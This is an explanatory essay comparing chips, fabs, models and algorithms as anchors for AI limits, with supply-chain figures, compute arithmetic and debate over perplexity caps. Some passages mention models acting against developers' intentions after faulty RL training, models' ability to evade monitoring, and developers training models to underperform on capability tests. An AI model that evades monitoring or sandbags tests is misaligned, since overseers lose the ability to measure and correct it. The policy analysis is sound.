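# Anchoring AI limits to chips and fabrication instead of models or algorithms

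## What does it mean to tie an AI limit to hardware?

A modern AI system, such as a chatbot, is built around a model, which is a very large file of numbers. In a training run, a developer adjusts these numbers step by step until the model predicts its training data well. This can take tens of thousands of AI chips running for months. AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the large parallel calculations of AI. The finished model runs on the same kind of chip each time somebody uses it.

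An AI limit is a rule, in domestic law or in a treaty, that caps some AI activity or allows it only with permission. Somebody has to check compliance, so the rule needs an anchor, which is something inspectors can measure, such as the size of a training run or a model's score on a test. A limit tied to hardware is anchored instead to chips, the factories that make them, or the machines inside those factories. Governments already have rules of this kind, though they wrote most of them to keep advanced chips away from rivals.

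### From the lithography machine to the chatbot

The supply chain begins with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. They cost about $250 million each, and the Dutch government has restricted their export since 2019, according to Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*. The restrictions are meant to slow China's chip industry. To promote AI safety, Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed in a Dutch newspaper that ASML sell its most advanced machines only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely. Van Gerven (2026), in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, reports the proposal and rejects it, arguing that only international agreements can meaningfully restrain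 AI.

EUV machines go to fabs, the factories that make chips. Nvidia, Google and others design AI chips, but TSMC, whose fabs are mostly in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the leading designs, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *What you need to know about AI chips*. Inside the fab, light passes through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and chemicals then etch away the exposed pattern. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes hundreds of such steps before a saw divides the wafer into separate chips. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that come mainly from three firms. TSMC joins this memory to the chips in a process called advanced packaging. A shortage of logic wafers, HBM or packaging can hold back the supply of AI computing, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* points out. A deliberate limit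 on any one of them should have the same effect, as long as nobody finds a substitute.

Limits early in the supply chain act slowly but last long. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a draft treaty article on the website If Anyone Builds It, presumes approval for sales of AI chips between member states but not for sales of chipmaking equipment, because a chip serves for a few years, whereas a country that built its own production and then left the treaty could keep making chips for many more. Early limits are also imprecise, because TSMC makes smartphone chips too, and a count of lithography machines does not show which wafers are for AI.

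Rules can also apply to finished chips. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a 2026 US regulation allows some AI chips into China only if shipments there stay below half the volume shipped to US customers. Most chips end up in data centres, in clusters that act as one machine, and rules can apply to those clusters too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft for a coalition of states, would forbid anyone to gather more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

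After the data centre, the rest of the chain is software. The same draft agreement limits training runs, prohibiting those above one size and requiring approval for those above a smaller one. A rule can also apply to a finished model if the model passes some test of ability. The last stage is the deployed service. The EU's AI Act lists reach among its criteria for a model with systemic risk, and presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access. The US chip regulation also applies at this stage, since it requires data centres to screen customers who use the chips remotely.

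### The units

The basic unit of AI computing is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, such as an addition, on numbers that can have fractional parts. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the total number of operations is measured in FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older chip that at full speed performs 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

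Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents instead of simply counting chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the figure for the H100, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's chip designers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

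The H100-equivalent is based on chips' specifications on paper, and it leaves out memory and the links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A cap written in H100-equivalents would have captured only the 2.6-fold growth.

### What a hardware limit holds, and what it leaves free

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compute the total for a training run from four quantities:

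training compute = chips × speed × utilisation × time

Speed is the peak speed of one chip. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chips reach in practice. It is typically 20% to 60% for language models, because parts of each chip must wait for data or earlier results.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, and a year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. At 40% utilisation one chip therefore performs

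10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP a year.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP then needs about 8,000 H100s for a year, or 0.04% of the 20 million H100-equivalents above. Large runs usually take two to four months, which raises the requirement to between 24,000 and 48,000 chips. The result also depends on utilisation and number format. The year-long run needs about 16,000 chips at 20% utilisation and about 5,300 at 60%, while switching to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the speed and halves the count. The conversion is accurate enough for order-of-magnitude estimates, but not for settling a dispute about whether a developer close to the limit has exceeded it.

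Training compute is still not a measure of what the developer gets. Better model designs, training methods and data let a later developer reach the same performance with fewer operations, and algorithmic efficiency is the name for how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Effective compute takes both into account. Heim and Koessler define it as the training compute that a developer would have needed for the same performance had algorithms not improved. As an identity:

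effective compute = chips × speed × utilisation × time × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency equals 1 at a chosen starting date. If it rises to 4 some years later, 2,000 H100s running for a year can produce a model that once took 8,000, and an inspector who counts chips will record a project a quarter of the size. The identity is a simplification because efficiency depends on how performance is measured, so the gain may differ between prediction error and a mathematics test.

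A hardware limit restricts the number of chips and their speed, and a count of H100-equivalents is the product of the two. Whoever operates the chips still controls their utilisation and how long they run, but an evader can gain only a limited amount from either. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so a developer who starts from 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5. Running time is less strictly bounded, although Erben and colleagues report a common belief that training runs are unlikely ever to last more than a year. A hardware limit does not restrict algorithmic efficiency at all, which has no known ceiling of this kind and improves quickly enough to matter within the life of a treaty.

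### Training-compute thresholds are a hybrid

The best-known limits in AI law are measured in FLOP. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The draft international agreement goes further. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. These training-compute thresholds are only partly hardware limits, though they are often treated as such. FLOP measure work done by hardware, but the rules regulate a software event, the training of a particular model.

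One sign of this is that a developer can calculate training compute without looking at a chip. Each of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers in the file) requires about two operations when the model reads a token (a short piece of text), and about four more when training works backwards to correct the model. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from this formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. They nonetheless recommend that regulators start from hardware records, which are simpler to check and reveal fewer trade secrets.

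Someone also has to decide where a training run begins and ends. The AI Act's recitals include fine-tuning (later training on narrower data) and generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the compute and many different firms may repeat it on the same model. Yet they also cite estimates that improvements after the main run can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. Erben and colleagues would include all computation that directly changes the released model, but not abandoned experiments or reusable synthetic data. If a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into one, they suggest counting only the largest component instead of the 10^26 total, though they admit that a developer could hide compute this way. Inspecting the chips can't settle which definition to use, because the chips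 do the same work under each.

A pure hardware rule avoids the problem because it applies regardless of what the chips are doing. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, had a rule of each type. Developers had to report models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and owners had to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s. Unlike a training threshold, a chip limit also constrains the use of models after training, which takes up most AI computing according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

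Limits on chips and limits on training runs can support each other. Sastry and colleagues note that a cluster's specifications show whether it could carry out a run of a given size. The draft agreement allows 16 H100s without monitoring. At 40% utilisation, these chips would need about five years to reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP, so the cap on chips largely enforces the ban. But they would take only 18 days to pass 10^22 FLOP, the point at which runs require approval, so the coalition would need something other than the chip count to enforce that requirement.

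### Five tests of a good anchor

Heim and Koessler judge metrics for AI regulation by six features, including whether a metric tracks risk, is easy to measure, resists circumvention and can be verified by outsiders. They were considering metrics for an initial filter that selects models for closer study. In a treaty between states that distrust each other, the anchor has to meet a higher standard, particularly for durability and resistance to concealment, while limiting paperwork for small firms matters less. These requirements lead to five tests for an anchor.

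1. Inspectors can count it. Two teams working separately should arrive at about the same figure. Chips do well here, and so, within limits, does training compute: Erben and colleagues report that estimates from hardware and from model design differ by a factor of two at most.

2. It is hard to hide. A large AI data centre draws tens of megawatts and is usually visible from above. Sastry and colleagues warn, though, that an owner could put one underground, and that most large data centres hold ordinary computers, so an image of the building does not prove that AI chips are inside.

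3. It is hard to replace. An anchor fails if evaders can do the same work with something the limit does not cover. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk worked out that 10,000 laptops running for a month could in principle supply the compute behind GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. The laptops would have cost $24 million, several times the original training bill, and the slow connections between them made the scheme unworkable in practice. It was a poor substitute, then, but the test has to be repeated as methods of distributed training improve.

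4. It tracks the danger. More of the anchor should mean more of the harm that the limit exists to prevent. For general-purpose models, performance improves fairly smoothly with training compute. The link is weaker for specialised tools in biology, which according to Heim and Koessler need about a hundredth of the compute.

5. It keeps its meaning over time. A number that separates dangerous projects from harmless ones in the year of signature should still do so ten years later, or the parties need an agreed way to change it. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold in light of better algorithms and hardware. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal for an international agency modelled on the one for atomic energy, would let that agency lower its computation limit as algorithms improve. In both cases the drafters expected their first number to go stale.

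## Why limit chips instead of models or algorithms?

To build a model, a developer needs data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Lawmakers could anchor a limit to any of these or to the finished model. Sastry and colleagues make the best-known case for compute. They argue that anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model at almost no cost and share the copy while keeping the original, whereas a chip can only be in one place. In their view, compute is a good point for governments to intervene because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain.

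### The four properties of compute

Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips, in data centres that draw a great deal of power. The model, its training data and its code take up hardly any room. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, so at two bytes each it takes up about 810 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Its roughly 15 trillion tokens of training text would fill a few large hard disks, and the training code is far smaller. No satellite or customs officer will find files like these, and an inspector who does find one can't know how many other copies exist.

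A good is excludable if its owner, or a government, can stop other people from using it. A state can refuse to sell chips to a buyer, who must then go without or smuggle them. Algorithms and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are excludable for as long as developers keep them secret, as many do. But after a single theft or publication, neither the owner nor a court can take an algorithm back. Much training data is hard to withhold because it comes from the public internet. Chips are not perfectly excludable either, since a developer can rent them remotely from a data centre in another country.

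Chips are also easier to quantify, though by a smaller margin. Inspectors can count chips and multiply by their speed. Algorithms have no unit of measurement, and although data can be measured in tokens and models in parameters, these counts are less informative. A trillion tokens of textbooks is more useful than a trillion tokens of advertising, and a small model that trained for longer can outperform a larger one.

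A handful of firms dominate chip design, EUV lithography and fabrication, so a regulator has few companies to watch. Only a few companies train the leading models too, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama, anyone with enough chips can run the model and train it further, and the regulator has far more people to watch. Concentration is the least secure of chips' advantages, because new competitors could break up the supply chain. Chips should stay easier than files to find, withhold and count, because they will always be physical objects.

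Sastry and colleagues do not claim that controls on compute are enough. They warn that progress in algorithms and hardware can erode such controls, that some small specialised models may be dangerous, and that controls give countries a reason to build separate supply chains. They would exempt small-scale computing and have governments periodically revisit the list of controlled technologies. The 19 co-authors disagree about which controls would be desirable.

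The UN Scientific Advisory Board has since taken up the argument in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief that gives the views of the board's scientists, not of the UN. The brief repeats the four properties and adds another before them, that compute is necessary. According to the brief, the compute used to train leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, which works out to about a millionfold increase. The added property matters because something easy to find and count is still useless as an anchor if developers can do without it.

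The board examines how parties, including geopolitical rivals, could verify each other's claims about AI. It turns to compute partly because the tools for understanding a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to prove anything about them to another party. It also warns that smugglers could divert chips, someone could plant a backdoor in the checking equipment, and a developer could move its work to rented machines abroad. Some engineers hope to build devices into chips to report how the chips are used. Expert estimates of what this would take range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Counting chips does not require such devices, but checking what the chips are computing might.

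### A limit on models: the perplexity proposal

The main alternative is to measure the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI companies should share one measure of progress and use it to set safety standards. The measure is perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts text. An evaluator gives the model a text that it has not seen in training and records the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

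log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

where p₁ is the probability of the first token, and so on. A perfect predictor would score 0. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, which means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely options. A log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a choice between two.

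OpenAI published this score for 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that the test text came from OpenAI's own codebase and that the scores are for base models. A base model has been through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, but no later training. A base model's log-perplexity is therefore also called its pretraining loss.

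Pachocki argues that a model's score for guessing the next token tracks its general ability, starting from the equivalence between prediction and compression. A program can store a text in very few bits if it gives the shortest codes to whatever a good predictor expects, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. To predict the next line of a computer program well, a model has to learn a good deal about what the program does. In Pachocki's view, most other AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of text, and progress in compression is the main source of surprising new abilities. OpenAI's record fits this view. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, while the models went from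 fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and then to results on open problems in mathematics.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7. He does not know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to get worse in that range. He therefore proposes "common limits" that developers promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI well enough, for instance with a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Stanciuc points out that Pachocki gives neither a first limit nor a starting date. There may be little time to choose a limit, because Cotra and colleagues calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, a model at 0.8 would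 reach 0.7 in about eight months, compared with four and a half years at the old rate.

The best argument against hardware limits is that a chip count measures an input, while perplexity measures a result, which is closer to the danger. Better algorithms can lower a model's perplexity without changing the chip count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* adds that training techniques differ in how much ability they yield per unit of compute, so even an exact total of FLOP can mislead. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a collection of reactions by Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator from the evaluation group METR similarly argues that perplexity is a better guide than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

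### What perplexity misses

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for good answers. Kaplan's figures, reported in Chinese by 凤凰网科技 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

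OpenAI's chart supports the objection. Mowshowitz notes that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later training, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. An industry cap set in 2023 just below GPT-4's log-perplexity would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He studied 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a line to predict each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and the log-perplexity of its base model. At a fixed log-perplexity, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points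 a year over the same period, so about 52% of the progress would remain under a cap (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to the leading closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

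Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies towards RL, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of RL environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on chips does not push companies towards RL, because RL runs on the same chips as pretraining.

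Developers could also manipulate perplexity. Under a cap, a developer wants a bad score, which is much easier to produce than a good one. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single such token in the test makes its perplexity infinite, even though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch this trick at once, but subtler versions probably exist, and Kaplan considers this kind of gaming almost free. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Even when a developer is honest, it could be hard to tell an improvement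 in its method from an attempt to evade the limit, for example if it started training its models to predict several tokens at a time.

Comparing companies is also difficult because each uses its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, observes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 1,200 for each. If one tokenizer cuts the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, the log-perplexities are 0.92 and 0.71. The second model then seems to be on the edge of Pachocki's range, although it predicts no better than the first.

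Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this problem. OpenAI staff replied to Manheim that adjusting for tokenizers is not hard and that they had not made a specific proposal. Ivanov used a score that does not depend on the tokenizer, and found that it made little difference whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture. Manheim's remaining complaint is that it is unfair for a company proposing a common rule in good faith to leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting. The tokenizer problem seems to be the easiest objection to perplexity to deal with, whereas a better formula cannot make a pretraining score account for RL.

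Pachocki acknowledges that companies are hard to compare by perplexity and that his proposal misses progress outside pretraining. He also lists two problems with deciding where to set the limit. Perplexity is detached from the tests developers act on, and nobody knows the lowest value it can reach. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, because it would slow development somewhat and could grow into a broader standard. Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These would cover more than perplexity does, but a company could still game the limits by training a model to do badly on a test of ability.

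Verification is a further problem if the parties to the limit are states. To measure perplexity, an inspector has to run the base model, or at least see the probabilities it assigns. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a way for two parties to run agreed code on a secret model and a secret test and learn only the result, but it doubts that this would withstand an attack by a state. The method also works only on declared models, so a government with a covert project could submit a weaker model for testing and keep the better one on a server elsewhere. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for the chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) argues that nearly every plan to slow AI down has this problem, because without verified records of compute, a company can follow a rule on some of its chips and hide or misreport the rest.

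### A limit on algorithms

A limit on algorithms would forbid certain research. Its drafters would have to describe that research in general terms, because a list of banned techniques would miss new ones. Larsen and Dean have tried to write such a description for a plan in which AI companies move compute away from "capabilities R&D" and towards serving customers and safety research. Their definition covers any use of compute that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. Examples are experiments to improve algorithms, generating or filtering training data, and training stronger models. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. A tool that finds errors in training data might make a model both more honest and better at mathematics. A cheaper way of running models cuts customers' bills, but it also lets researchers do more experiments.

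Larsen and Dean can accept a vague boundary because their plan limits research by counting chip-hours. Each company would log every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip and the time taken. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs into categories, and an independent auditor would verify the totals. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts the share of compute it spends on capabilities R&D from 64% to 19%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a related measure of how the company allocates its compute. It also covers how much of the company's research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents.

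Research that uses few chips would not stand out in such a log. Sastry and colleagues point out that the inventors of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about as much compute and data as earlier researchers. Inspectors could instead interview scientists, read internal papers and encourage whistleblowers. These methods have some chance of working at a company that has agreed to inspections, but much less at a secret institute, where the important work may be a conversation at a whiteboard.

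There is also no good way to count ideas, so an inspector could not measure how much of a limit a country had used. One possible measure is the compute an algorithm saves, with an idea that halves the compute needed for training counting as a factor of two. But nobody knows the saving until someone tests the idea, which the ban forbids. The saving can also change with the task and the size of the model, and an idea that is useless alone may be useful in combination with another.

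Exceeding a chip limit is also easier to reverse than breaking a research ban. A country that builds too many chips can hand over or destroy the surplus, which puts the other parties roughly back where they were, but no penalty can make a researcher forget a better training method. If the method is published, even countries that kept the rules can use it. A ban can still deter people and slow the spread of results, which is presumably why some draft agreements prohibit certain research in addition to limiting chips. But a research ban can't serve as the anchor, because inspectors can't use it to measure how much of something exists or to confirm that a violation has ended.

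### The three anchors compared

The table applies the five tests of a good anchor. For models it assumes a limit on perplexity, the most concrete recent proposal.

| Test | Chips and fabs | Models (perplexity) | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, in chips or H100-equivalents | Yes, with access to the model, a shared test text and a correction for tokenizers | No; ideas have no unit |
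| Is it hard to hide? | Hard for large clusters, easier for small ones | Easy to hide, since a model is a file | Very easy to hide |
| Is it hard to replace? | Fairly hard; ordinary computers are a poor substitute | Easy; RL adds ability at the same perplexity | Easy; a different idea may give the same gain |
| Does it track the danger? | Loosely; it leaves out algorithmic efficiency | More closely, but it leaves out later training | Only together with the chips that run the algorithm |
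| Does it keep its meaning over time? | Less and less as algorithms improve | Better for gains in pretraining, but not for gains in RL | No; new ideas fall outside any list |

Chips do best on the first three tests and models on the fourth. Perplexity leads on the fifth as long as most progress comes from pretraining, but not in years like 2023 to 2025, when most progress came from elsewhere. Algorithms come last on almost every test.

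The weight each test deserves depends on who is making the agreement. Pachocki and Kaplan are thinking of a few companies that already publish data about their models. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors, and evaluators with that access could measure perplexity and look for cheating. For companies like these, a limit on models is practical and probably fairer, since it distinguishes efficient developers from wasteful ones. Rival states are unlikely to let each other into their most secret laboratories, and inspectors can't measure a model they never see. An agreement between such states therefore has to put ease of counting and difficulty of hiding ahead of how closely a measure tracks the danger.

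A limit on chips also has the advantage of applying before training starts, and a limit on fabs applies years before that. A developer can forecast a model's perplexity, but an inspector can't measure it until the model, or an early version of it, exists. By then somebody may have copied the weights.

Unused progress can build up under either a chip limit or a perplexity limit. Larsen and colleagues expect companies under a perplexity cap to keep discovering better algorithms, which thieves could steal or the companies could use all at once if the cap ended. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports the same concern from Anthropic. Larsen and colleagues concede that moving compute away from research has a similar weakness, because a company could move it back. A limit on making chips is slower to undo, because a country that left the agreement would first have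 to produce the missing chips. However, any algorithms its researchers had found in the meantime would make its existing chips more useful.

Parties could also cap chips and use measurements of models to adjust the cap. Each year they would measure the best models that declared projects had trained under the cap, both before and after RL. If those models kept improving, the parties would have evidence that the cap had become too loose and a basis for lowering it. But a developer that wanted to keep its chips would still have a reason to make its models look weak. The method would also fail if a covert project had better algorithms than the declared ones, because the measurements would then understate what its hidden chips could do.

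## How long will advanced chip production stay in a few hands?

Supply chain concentration is the least secure of chips' advantages as an anchor for AI limits. It depends on a few chokepoints, which are steps that few firms can perform and that others cannot quickly take over. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each dual-use item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

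While production is concentrated in a few factories, the states that host the firms can block sales to a country, or inspectors can visit the factories and count what they make. Blocking sales doesn't work against a country that has built its own supply chain, but inspections may still work.

### The chokepoints

ASML, the only seller of EUV machines, relies on 5,100 suppliers, and each machine contains more than 100,000 components, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Commercial development began in 1997, and TSMC made its first 5 nm chips with the machines in 2020. (Chipmakers name each generation of their process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more densely packed transistors.) TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML to sustain more than a decade of work without a commercial product. Canon and Nikon tried to build EUV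 machines and failed. A newcomer today would also have to replace ASML's suppliers. The optics come from a Carl Zeiss subsidiary that works only with ASML on EUV, and ASML bought its light-source supplier, Cymer, in 2013. In the United States, Substrate is trying to build a rival machine that uses X-rays, and xLight is developing a new light source for ASML's own machines.

In 2024, ASML also had 98.7% of the market for the previous generation of machines, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), which focus light through a layer of water, and Nikon had the rest. Chipmakers can use these machines to make 7 nm chips, so a ban on EUV sales alone does not stop a country from making AI chips.

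TSMC's hold on advanced logic chips, the part of an AI chip that calculates, is almost as complete, and in advanced packaging it has no competitor of similar scale or yield, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*. Yield is the share of chips that work, and it explains much of TSMC's lead. If defects fall evenly across a wafer,

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × chip area in mm²)

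In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of the 137 mm² phone chips made with a process work. With the same density of defects, only 12% of 800 mm² AI chips would work. A company can therefore be good at making phone chips and still lose most of its AI chips to defects. Companies lower the defect rate mainly through practice, and TSMC has far more money and customers to support that practice than its Chinese rival SMIC. TSMC's revenue was $122 billion in 2025, while SMIC's was $8 billion in 2024. Outside China, Samsung is the most obvious alternative to TSMC, since both began using EUV machines commercially in 2019.

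The three main makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. They must connect the thin layers of each stack without ruining any, and they keep improving their HBM. Epoch AI expects them to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new plants by 2030. The main newcomers are China's CXMT and the smaller XMC, whose HBM is about two generations behind.

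Chip design is the weakest chokepoint. Nvidia leads, partly because developers have written so much software for its chips, but Google designs its own, and so do Huawei, Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba in China. New designers don't need to build a fab, but they still rely on other companies for fabrication, high-bandwidth memory and packaging, so their entry does little to loosen control over those steps.

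### China's output in 2026

China is trying to develop its own version of every step in advanced chip production. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it exposes each layer of a chip several times with DUV machines. A single exposure prints features of the 28 nm generation, and Tom's Hardware notes that repeated exposures can reach 7 nm but cause alignment errors and lower the yield. SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC's process also depends on imported equipment. China bought about 180 DUV machines from abroad between 2021 and 2024.

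Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips. Its Ascend 950 performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output therefore has less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei cannot meet demand in China and has put off selling AI chips abroad.

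Memory is what holds Huawei back most. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million HBM stacks before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stock to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips contain Chinese HBM. Some 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest rely on stockpiled or smuggled stacks. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would be about 200 times smaller than Nvidia's. Epoch AI splits this gap into two factors:

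gap in output = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

For 2026 the two factors are 73 and 2.7, which multiply to about 200. Epoch AI expects them to be 11 and 9 in 2028, for a total gap of about 100. CXMT's expansion would close most of the memory gap, but Nvidia's chips would improve so much that the total gap would only halve. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei presented a faster schedule for its new chips in September 2026, but a faster schedule does not produce more memory.

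China's data centres are smaller too. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest in China, has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 by early 2028.

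Chinese chips are nonetheless good enough for commercial use. On 1 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek announced that Huawei's Ascend 950DT serves its V4.1 Flash model to users at large scale. DeepSeek reports that, with inputs averaging 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and the rest followed at 138 tokens per second (连, *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, 2026). It also released the code, which should help other companies use the same chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Training a model is harder than running a finished one. DeepSeek tried to train its earlier R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia.

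China's small share of world output is reassuring for someone who wants the United States to stay ahead, but China could still break a fixed limit. On paper, Huawei's production in 2026 could supply about 110 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, each using 8,000 H100-equivalents for a year, and Horinger alone could finish one in five weeks. If Huawei's less mature software cut utilisation from 40% to 10%, Horinger would still need only about five months. Denying China chips can therefore keep it behind the leaders, but no longer below the thresholds in today's laws.

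### The EUV effort since December 2025

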